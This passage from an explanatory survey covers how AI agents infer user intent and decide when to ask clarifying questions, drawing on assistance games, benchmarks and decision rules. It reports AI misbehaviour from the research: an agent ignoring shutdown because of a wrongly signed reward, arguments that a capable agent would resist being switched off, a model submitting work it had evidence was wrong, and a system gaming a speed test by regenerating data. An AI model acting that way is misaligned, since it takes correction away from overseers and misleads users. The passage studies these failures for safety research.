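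The first attempt used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through future moves. The network estimates which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next, and the search uses these estimates to choose an action.

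Training requires a simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, trained a model to imitate them, and added planning so that it built at a human pace. They then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained more like today's language models:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
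| Trained to predict the builder's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In an earlier comparison with a different simulated builder, the best version of PPO built 7.2% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27.0%.

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had placed several wrong blocks and the person broke one or two, it removed the rest.

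These results show that an assistant can infer a goal from an enormous set. They are weaker evidence that assistance games work better than the way developers train language models. The imitating assistant learned from only nine sessions with an expert, and the study included no assistant trained on human ratings. The game also avoids two difficulties of ordinary requests. Its reward is exact, and the assistant has a suitable prior because the training and test houses come from the same collection.

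### Behaviour and simplicity don't determine preferences

All these methods need a likelihood, an assumption about how people's wishes lead to their words and actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* whether a machine could also learn this connection from behaviour. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The machine observes only the behaviour, p(R).

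Any reward can explain any behaviour if we assume a strange enough way of turning goals into actions. Suppose a user always books the cheapest room. The user may want to save money and be good at it, may want to spend as much as possible but always do the opposite of what would achieve this, or may want nothing in particular and book cheap rooms by reflex. Observing more bookings won't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same bookings.

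Scientists normally deal with such a problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and show that this doesn't help either:

- Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. "Wants to save money and is competent" is therefore about as simple as its opposite.
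- The explanation "wants nothing and just does this" contains little beyond the behaviour itself, so it is close to the shortest explanation possible.
- A realistic explanation has to include detailed information about a person's biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate or for wine. It is therefore probably longer.

The first two points are theorems for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the last but call it a conjecture.

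People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that observation alone can't supply, and that machines need such "normative assumptions" too. Inverse reward design already makes one when it assumes that designers are reasonably good at getting what they want. Their result therefore doesn't rule out the method, but it does mean that data can't fully test the method's central assumption. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem in principle, because an answer is also behaviour, and a machine has to assume that answers are usually sincere. That assumption is safe for a hotel booking, but less safe when people are mistaken about their own wishes.

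### When the true task isn't among the hypotheses

Bayes' rule only distributes probability among the interpretations an agent considers. Suppose a booking agent assumes that a user wants either the cheapest hotel or the nearest one. The user actually needs a step-free entrance, so on three trips they book hotel C, the only hotel with one, though it is neither the cheapest nor the nearest. If the agent expects someone who wants the cheapest hotel to choose C 5% of the time, and someone who wants the nearest to choose it 1% of the time, the three bookings favour "cheapest" by 125 to 1. An agent that started from even odds would then be more than 99% sure, wrongly, that the user wants the cheapest hotel.

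Even the favoured hypothesis gave those three bookings a probability of only about 1 in 8,000, which is a warning sign that the agent's model may be wrong. An agent can check how well its model predicts people's choices and stop trusting the model if it predicts them badly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) discusses a check of this kind for assistance games, and points out that it protects people only if the rest of the agent's model is sound. The paper analyses an agent that ignores instructions to shut down because its representation of the reward has a wrong sign, and argues that many other errors could have the same effect.

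Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also accept that their method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. For instance, if Rob represented terrain only by its colour values, probably no weighting of them would express what Alice wants.

### Does an agent that has finished learning still defer?

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argues that uncertainty about the task can give an agent a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a robot's plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and the user knows which. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it announces the plan and lets the user switch it off, the user will do so only when the plan is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best by leaving the decision to the user.

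The advantage comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty. Once it is sure that the plan is worth +10, acting and waiting are equally good, and acting is better if the user might switch it off by mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that this defeats the proposal as a safety measure. A capable agent can refuse to be switched off, keep studying people until it has nothing useful left to learn, and then pursue its conclusion, which nobody can correct if it is wrong. Because the agent can foresee this, it has a reason to resist even while uncertain.

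*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports a debate about this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-authored *Inverse Reward Design* and *AssistanceZero*. Russell replied that an agent becomes certain of something terrible only if its prior gave the truth zero probability, which its designers should avoid. He added that if acting on the hypothesis closest to the truth would still deliver 99.9% of the possible benefit, people would probably be much better off than without the agent. He also argued that continuing to observe is an action, and that an agent unsure whether people would allow it to keep observing should let them decide.

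Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before the agent is certain. He expects every learning rule anyone can currently state to end up far from what people value. A rule that did reach the right answer would produce an agent that is safe to leave running, but people still could not switch it off.

The two mostly disagree about whether an agent could end up with a wrong model that no evidence corrects. If the agent's hypotheses include the truth and its likelihood is right, it stops deferring only after learning what people want, when little is left to correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes a correct likelihood hard to guarantee, because more observation won't necessarily repair a wrong one. The booking agent that is 99% sure its user wants the cheapest hotel could dismiss an objection as a slip, so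 its cancel button should work however confident the agent is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) similarly aims for goals that people can update through proper channels.

### How well current models recover intentions

Language models don't usually calculate these probabilities explicitly, but researchers can measure how often the models identify the right task. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, took complete tasks from three benchmarks, on shopping, professional work and computer programming, and rewrote each as a vague request. The vaguest version of a request for a toy excavator was "I need something to keep him busy". The model could talk to a simulated user for up to 15 turns before it committed to a task. In a separate conversation, it ranked 15 candidates, one of which was the original task.

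With the vaguest requests, the 14 models on average ranked the right task first in 22% of shopping cases, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of programming tasks. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The best results were 54%, 40% and 61%. The models were from the same generation as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, so current models may do better. The score is also strict, because someone who wants to keep a child busy might be happy with several of the 15 toys.

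Models that were good at a task weren't necessarily good at identifying it. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on the original shopping benchmark, but the best scored almost three times as high as the worst on a measure of how highly they ranked the right product. GPT-5.4 typically committed after one or two turns.

Dai and colleagues also asked 50 people to play the assistant for five products, using more concrete requests. People identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median one. Their lead over the best model is within the margin of error. Most models beat people at identifying the right dog treats, but people did better on the travel mug, which 13 of the 14 models never got right.

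In a further test, models read conversations that people had conducted and made their own guesses. Their median score rose from about 25% to 49.5%, and eight models beat the people who had asked the questions. The models were apparently good enough at inference but collected poor evidence. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning raised a small model's shopping score only from 15% to 24%, but it reduced how often the model was confident and wrong from 53% to 19%.

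*Turning Intent into Specifications*, by Wang, Han and colleagues, introduces SpecBench, a benchmark that tests agents on work similar to a software designer's. It has 50 projects and 48 simulated users. An agent receives a short request and a summary of the user's earlier conversations about other projects, and may ask a limited number of questions. It then predicts the user's answers to 80 design questions, such as whether a storage service should let people recover deleted files. The score excludes questions on which the user has no strong preference. In a second test, the agent writes a full specification and a panel of language models grades it.

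Wang and colleagues tested three commercial coding agents and their own agent, Buddy. Buddy first asks three simulated users, built from the real user's history, about each design choice. One has the full profile, one is missing a fifth of the profile's details, and one has no profile. Buddy makes a choice itself only if all three confidently agree, and asks the real user about the rest.

| Agent | Cases in which ten questions improved the predictions | Average grade for the specification, out of 5 |
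|---|---|---|
| Buddy, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 4.28 |
| Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 4.24 |
| Cursor CLI, with GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 4.19 |
| Gemini CLI, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 3.52 |

Gemini CLI stopped early in 17% of runs, although its instructions were to continue until it was confident about every choice. Its underlying model was also older than the others, so the result may reflect the model more than the agent's design. Buddy and Claude Code used the same model, so comparing them is fairest. Their specifications were almost equally good, but Buddy asked far fewer questions.

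A user's past behaviour can also mislead an agent. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who wanted a minimal personal website and now needs a company dashboard with many features. An agent that assumes the user still wants a minimal design is relying on a preference from a different kind of project.

Both benchmarks use language models to simulate users. Dai and colleagues found similar scores with their simulated users (42%) and with real ones (41%). But the real users were describing tasks they had already completed, so they knew what they wanted. Someone who asks for "something to keep him busy" may not have a particular toy in mind, in which case the agent has to help them form an intention rather than infer an existing one.

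## Deciding when to ask and what to ask

An agent that can't infer what a user meant can ask. Questions take up the user's time and delay the work, so a question is worthwhile only if the answer is likely to improve the result enough to justify both.

### The value of asking

The value of asking a question is how much better the outcome is expected to be if the agent hears the answer before acting. Suppose the booking agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the $450 covers the whole stay and a 30% chance that it is a nightly limit. Suppose also that the user would accept a longer journey if necessary. The table shows how well each hotel would suit the user, scored out of 10.

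| Hotel | Limit for the whole stay (70%) | Limit per night (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.8 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

If the agent acts without asking, its best choice is to book A, with an expected score of 6.8. If it asks first, it can book A when the limit covers the whole stay and B when the limit is per night. Its expected score is then 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 10 = 8.6. The value of asking is 8.6 − 6.8 = 1.8, so the agent should ask if the inconvenience to the user is less than 1.8 points on the same scale.

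In general, for a question with possible answers y, and actions a whose usefulness to the user is U(a), the value of asking is

Σ P(y) × maxₐ E[U(a) | y] − maxₐ E[U(a)].

The sum runs over the possible answers, E is the expected value, and maxₐ is the maximum over actions. *Value of Information* (2026) turns this into a rule for language-model agents. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from the value of each candidate question and asks the one with the highest positive result. When no question has a positive result, it stops asking and acts.

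An answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. If the agent were 88% sure that the limit covered the whole stay, the value of asking would fall from 1.8 to about 0.7, because it would probably still book A after hearing the answer. The value of asking also depends on which options are available. If hotel B were sold out, the answer could only switch the agent from A to C, which is one point better on the nightly reading, and asking would be worth 0.3.

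### Information gain

Many methods choose questions by expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer will reduce the agent's uncertainty. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. With probabilities of 70% and 30%, the uncertainty about the hotel budget is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits.

A truthful answer removes all 0.88 bits whether or not hotel B still has rooms, but it is six times as valuable if rooms are left. The most informative question is therefore not always the most useful. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive can settle the choice, while asking which airline the user prefers can't help with it, even though the answer may reveal a lot about the user.

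Information gain has the practical advantage that the agent doesn't need to score every outcome. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, use it in a method that repeats these steps:

1. A language model writes several solutions that satisfy the stated requirements.
2. It proposes questions that might distinguish between them.
3. The method works out how each question would divide the solutions and asks the one with the most information gain, less any cost.
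4. It adds the answer to the requirements.

If every solution is equally likely, the best yes-or-no question divides them in half. With 16 candidate programs, a question that separates eight from the other eight yields 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single program from the other 15 yields only about 0.34 bits on average. Questions with more possible answers can yield more, but at the extreme, the system lists all 16 programs and asks the user to pick one, and the user must then compare them all.

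This method resolved ambiguity better than asking a model directly for a good question, both in a game of 20 questions and in code generation. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat all the solutions as equally likely because a model's idea of what people usually want may be wrong for a particular user. This protects users with unusual wishes, but it also gives a far-fetched reading as much weight as an obvious one. The sampled solutions can also differ because the model made mistakes, and the question may then be about something the request already specifies.

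### Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) tested information gain in a cooperative version of Battleship. On each turn, a "captain" can either shoot at ships hidden on an 8 × 8 board or ask a yes-or-no question of a "spotter" who can see them. Forty-two people played 126 games, which produced 931 questions with agreed correct answers. The human spotters answered 92.5% of them correctly.

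The captain has to allow for wrong answers. If the true answer is "yes" with probability p, and the spotter gives the wrong answer with probability ε, the expected information gain is

H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε),

where H(x) is the uncertainty about an event with probability x. An even question (p = ½) gains 1 bit if the spotter is never wrong. If the spotter is wrong 10% of the time, it gains only 0.53 bits.

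Grand and colleagues had language models propose questions and translate them into short programs. A separate procedure generated many boards consistent with the game so far and ran each program on them to estimate the question's information gain. The captain decided whether to ask by comparing its chance of a hit now with its expected chance after the best question. It discounted the later chance slightly because an earlier hit is better. This is a simple version of the value-of-asking rule that looks only one turn ahead.

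Without this help, 18.5% of the questions asked by Llama 4 Scout, a fairly small model, could not have given it any new information. With it, Llama 4 Scout's win rate against people rose from 8% to 82%. It also beat GPT-5 in 67% of games, up from none, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing “Battleship”* (2026) reports that the method also raised success rates in the game *Guess Who?*, from 30% to 72% for Llama 4 Scout and from 62% to 90% for GPT-4o.

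GPT-5, which already beat the average human player at Battleship, improved only slightly, and every model still found expert players hard to beat. Battleship also suits the method unusually well because its rules determine exactly which boards are possible, whereas nobody can similarly generate everything a user might mean by "a room near the conference".

### Ambig-SWE

In real tasks, an agent also has to notice when it needs to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 issues (reports of bugs and requests for changes) from SWE-bench Verified, whose reviewers had judged them sufficiently specified. GPT-4o shortened each issue, removing much of the detail. Six models then worked on the issues in three settings: with the full text, with the short version, and with the short version plus a simulated user. The simulated user, also GPT-4o, could answer only from the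 full text and a list of the files that needed changing.

When the prompt required agents to ask questions, every model solved significantly more of the short issues, with relative improvements of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full text. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

In another experiment, questions were optional and each agent received either the full or the short version of an issue. The neutral prompt told agents they could ask if anything was unclear, and the strong prompt told them asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model failed to ask about a short issue and how often it asked needlessly about a full one.

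| Model | Neutral prompt: failed to ask / asked needlessly | Strong prompt: failed to ask / asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 66% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% / 30% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures with the strong prompt. For Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Sonnet 3.5, the prompt mostly increased the number of questions, whether or not anything was missing. Encouraging DeepSeek-v2 to ask questions made it ask less. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the gaps in these tests may also have been easier to notice than natural ones, since real incomplete issues tend to contain more technical detail than GPT-4o's short versions.

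The models also differed in what they asked. When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four per issue and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, but they obtained a similar amount of new information. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, and some of their questions were about details they could have found in the code.

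### LHAW

*LHAW* tests newer models on longer tasks. Its pipeline deletes one or two pieces of information from a task and runs agents on the altered task several times. An omission is "outcome-critical" if every run fails, "divergent" if the outcomes vary and some runs succeed, and "benign" if the agents reliably infer what is missing. The 285 resulting tasks come from the benchmarks MCP-Atlas (use of software tools), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (programming).

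The table gives results for 100 MCP-Atlas tasks. An agent succeeds if at least one of its three attempts does.

| Model | Complete task | Incomplete, can't ask | Incomplete, can ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
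| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The drop from the second column to the third overstates the harm of ordinary omissions. The researchers kept only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had all solved with complete specifications, and half of the omissions were ones that had made every trial run fail. The improvement from asking questions is more informative, and ranged from 21 to 32 percentage points across models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the most, at 32 points each, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions per point gained.

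In the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and stayed at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In the office tasks, being able to ask raised each model's score by only four to seven points, even though GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts.

### HiL-Bench

An agent may discover a gap in the specification only after it has started work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) therefore put three to five "blockers" in each of the 300 tasks in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, half of them programming tasks and half database queries. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguities and 22% are contradictions. For example, one query asks about "quick pit stops" but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. Agents can rarely guess the answers. In preliminary tests, at most 5% of attempts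 succeeded without help, while at least one model solved close to 90% of the tasks when given all the answers.

Most of the blockers in the database tasks become visible only when the agent explores the data. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description, the share of these blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of them.

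A language model plays the human. It returns a stored answer if a question targets a blocker, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues measure recall, the share of blockers an agent resolves, and precision, the share of its questions that target a blocker. They combine the two in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The table shows success within three attempts, first when the agent was given all the answers and then when it had to ask for them.

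| Model and type of task | Answers supplied | Had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
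| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The success rates look worse than the recall figures partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with an independent 80% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four in 41% of attempts. But recall was low too, so the strict pass rule doesn't explain the whole gap.

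Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for a question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, so a question was worth asking if it had more than a 25% chance of being relevant. It earned a further reward at the end for the share of blockers it had found. Training improved recall, precision and success on new tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned more than what to ask about in one domain.

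### Failing to notice, failing to ask and failing to use the answer

An agent that does badly on these benchmarks may not have noticed that information was missing, may have noticed but not asked, or may have asked and used the answer poorly. Low recall alone doesn't distinguish the first two cases, so Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly acted confidently on false beliefs, and giving them a way to ask changed little, which suggests that they hadn't noticed anything missing.

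Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed a problem and carried on. In the database tasks, the classifier flagged 20 cases in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up even though it could have asked for help. In eight of them, it submitted its work despite clear evidence that the result was wrong. Qwen 3 Coder also failed to ask for help in *Ambig-SWE*. It never asked when questions were optional, even though it obtained more information than any other model when it had to ask.

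Search agents sometimes look for more evidence when only the user can settle the matter. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DiscoBench, 211 web-research questions containing 463 ambiguities or factual errors. On a subset of these ambiguities and errors that nine models had all reached, agents got past 56.5% when they guessed at once, 51.9% when they searched at length and then guessed, and 93.4% when they searched and then asked. The agents chose their own approach, so they may have searched longest on the hardest cases, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 percentage points. Asking good questions was also a separate skill from knowing when to ask. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but about 95% of them were on target.

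Qwen 3 Coder also showed the clearest failure to use an answer. After the simulated user told it which files to change, it often searched the code for them again. It succeeded on 52% of the issues where it had obtained the file locations and 55% of the others. The two groups contained different issues, so the comparison doesn't show that having the answers harmed performance, but the answers evidently didn't help much.

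### Training and arranging agents to ask better questions

One way to catch gaps that would otherwise go unnoticed is to have a separate agent look for them. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) tested this on incomplete versions of SWE-bench Verified issues, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. One agent looked for missing information while another wrote the code. Together they solved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, and they asked fewer questions about simple issues than about complex ones.

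The decision to ask still depends on a model's judgment. *CONTRA* (2026) finds that this approach often misses necessary questions. Its method generates a wide range of possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions per task, it chose questions more accurately than *Ask or Assume?* did on a programming benchmark. This held for each of four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

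Another remedy is to train a model on which answers help and which ones users can give. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed different kinds of information from software issues. Across 700 of the resulting versions, success fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages and similar evidence of what had gone wrong appeared to matter most, followed by guidance on how to fix the problem, although the margins of error overlapped.

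They also compared questions that could be answered from the full issue with those that couldn't. Users can usually supply something they can see or copy, such as an error report or a version number. They are much less likely to know the order in which a program's internal components run.

The researchers then trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, to ask questions that are relevant, answerable, specific to the issue and not already answered in it. They tested it on 250 incomplete issues, with the same coding agent doing the work each time:

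| Who asked the questions | Issues solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three issues, so its main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. Without the reward for answerable questions, its success rate fell to 24.4%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the drop to unanswerable questions cluttering the coding agent's context. That can't be the whole explanation, because 34% of this version's questions were still answerable, compared with 37% for the full version. GPT-5 nano's questions were also 34% answerable, and they helped considerably more.

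CLEAT, the method of Huang and colleagues, directly learns the value of asking a question. During training, it takes an unfinished conversation and continues it several times with the agent asking a particular question first, and several times with the agent proceeding as it normally would. The difference in average success between the two sets of runs is the value of that question for that agent. A small separate model learns to predict these differences, and the agent learns from the same runs. In use, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value, provided that value is positive.

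This measure allows for an agent's limitations. A real agent may misunderstand an answer and do worse, whereas a perfect decision-maker can ignore the answer and so never loses by hearing it, apart from the burden of asking. The value also changes as the agent learns, so CLEAT keeps collecting new comparisons.

With the small model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten of its tests. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next-best method, and it judged whether a request was incomplete with 84.0% accuracy, compared with 77.5%. Some of the other leads were under one point, which is within the variation between runs.

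Huang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which questions to try during training. Choosing by predicted value worked better than choosing by information gain in all six tests. In two of them, customer service for an airline and for a telecoms company, choosing by information gain was 2 to 3.3 points worse than using no guidance. This may be because informative but unnecessary questions used up turns the agent needed for the task.

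### What asking costs

*LHAW* lists three drawbacks of asking a question: it interrupts the user, the work may stop until the reply arrives, and too many questions make users trust the agent less. The harm from asking also depends on the situation. If the conference hotels are filling up, the booking agent has to account for the chance that the best room will be gone before the user replies.

None of these benchmarks measures such costs in users' time or money, but *LHAW* tests whether agents respond to a description of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 300 attempts at the MCP-Atlas tasks under each of several descriptions of the user:

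| What the agent knew about the user | Questions | Average progress on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No way to ask | 0 | 39.3% |
| Very busy, interrupt only if essential | 124 | 56.0% |
| No description | 186 | 62.6% |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 64.9% |

The agent asked fewer questions when the user was busy, and the benefit of additional questions fell quickly. The 124 questions it asked the very busy user added about 0.13 points of progress each, while going from 186 to 266 questions added only about 0.03 points per extra question. Whether those last 80 questions were worthwhile depends on how much the user minds answering them.

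Users may also be unable to answer, or may answer wrongly. If the person booking the hotel is an assistant who has a 20% chance of not knowing what the $450 covers, the value of asking falls from 1.8 to 1.44. Wrong answers do more damage because the agent acts on them. If the assistant always answers but is wrong 10% of the time, the value falls to 1.06. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave such errors out of their method for simplicity, while Grand and colleagues include them.

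Simulated users can make asking look better than it is. They reply immediately, never lose patience, and have a complete written version of the task. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* may be more cooperative than real people. The one in DiscoBench has a prepared clue for each ambiguity, but a real user may have given an ambiguous description because they had forgotten the detail that would resolve it.

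The simulated human in HiL-Bench rejects questions that are too broad and resolves at most one blocker per question. If an agent asked, "How should I define the terms in this query?", a real colleague might explain all of them, but HiL-Bench could treat the question as irrelevant. The benchmark may therefore underestimate how well some agents would do with real people, even though its stored answers are always correct.

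## Choosing an acceptable solution while the meaning is uncertain

An agent that must act before the user's meaning is clear needs a rule for choosing an option that is acceptable under more than one reading of the request.

### Four rules for one booking

The table repeats the hotel scores from the example about asking, where there is a 70% chance that the $450 limit applies to the whole stay. It adds each hotel's worst score, which is the lower of its two scores, and its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best hotel under the same reading. For example, if the limit is nightly, A scores 4 and B scores 10, so A's regret is 6.

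| Hotel | Limit for the whole stay | Limit per night | Expected score | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the expected score books A. This assumes that its probabilities are roughly right and that the scores reflect how much each outcome matters. The probabilities don't have to be precise here, because A has the highest expected score whenever the chance of a limit on the whole stay is above 43%. Below 43%, B is the best choice, and C is not the best at any probability. The rule can fail badly if the agent has overlooked a reading or underestimated a serious harm. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that maximising expected utility on uncertain predictions carries a significant risk of a poor outcome, while never acting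 is safe but useless.

An agent that maximises the worst score books C. This rule requires no probabilities and suits cases where one outcome, such as the robot driving into lava, would be disastrous. But an improbable reading can determine the choice. The agent would book C even if it were 99% sure that the limit covered the whole stay. If it also considered that the conference might be in another city, all three hotels would have a worst score of 0, and the agent couldn't use the rule to choose between them.

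Minimising the largest regret also leads to C and needs no probabilities. The possibility of another city doesn't affect the choice, because all the hotels would then be equally bad and none would bring regret. The rule's weakness is that its result can depend on a hotel the agent won't book. If B sells out, the largest regret falls to 1 for A and 3 for C, so the agent switches from C to A even though neither hotel has changed.

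An agent can also accept only options that score at least 4 on every reading, which leaves A and C. It can then choose between them by expected score, which favours A, or by price. This rule assumes someone can say what score is good enough. A threshold of 5 would leave only C, and a threshold of 6 would leave no options.

*Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) describes a family of rules that lie between the worst case and the best case. The agent picks a percentile and compares the options by their outcomes at that percentile. Hotel A's 20th percentile is 4, because A has a 30% chance of scoring that low. Its median is 8. An agent that uses the 20th percentile therefore books C, and one that uses the median books A. Such an agent can ignore far-fetched readings, but it also ignores any disaster less probable than its chosen percentile.

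### Satisficing

Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing", a blend of "satisfying" and "sufficing", in the 1950s for accepting an option that is good enough. He used it to describe how people and organisations actually make decisions. They rarely know all their options and can't work out every consequence, so they set a minimum standard, look at options one at a time, and take the first that meets it. They raise the standard if acceptable options are plentiful and lower it if they find none.

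This saves a great deal of searching, because the agent doesn't have to compare each hotel with all the others. However, its choice depends on the order in which it considers them. With a threshold of 4 on both readings, an agent that starts with the cheapest hotel books A, while one that starts with the nearest hotel rejects B and books C. On a booking site, whoever controls the ranking could therefore influence the choice.

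A threshold also sets how much an agent must achieve without limiting how it may do so. The key-value store that regenerated its test data instead of storing it would have met a modest speed target just as easily as an ambitious one. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, raises a related problem for very capable systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human abilities.) A satisficing agent could meet its threshold by turning itself into a system that optimises as hard as possible, and the threshold would not rule this out.

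### Quantilisers

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor proposed a version of satisficing that limits the means as well as the target. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, summarises the idea. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human assistant might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It then works as follows:

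1. Rank the actions by expected usefulness.
2. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution.
3. Draw one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to its original probability.

Suppose a human assistant is equally likely to make any of 1,000 bookings, one of them through a fraudulent website that offers a very low price. The assistant would make that booking 0.1% of the time. An agent that maximises apparent usefulness would always choose the fraudulent booking if it ranked first. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 bookings that look most useful, so it would choose the fraudulent one at most 1% of the time.

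The same bound holds for any kind of harm. If γ(a) is the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and c(a) is its harm, which is never negative, then

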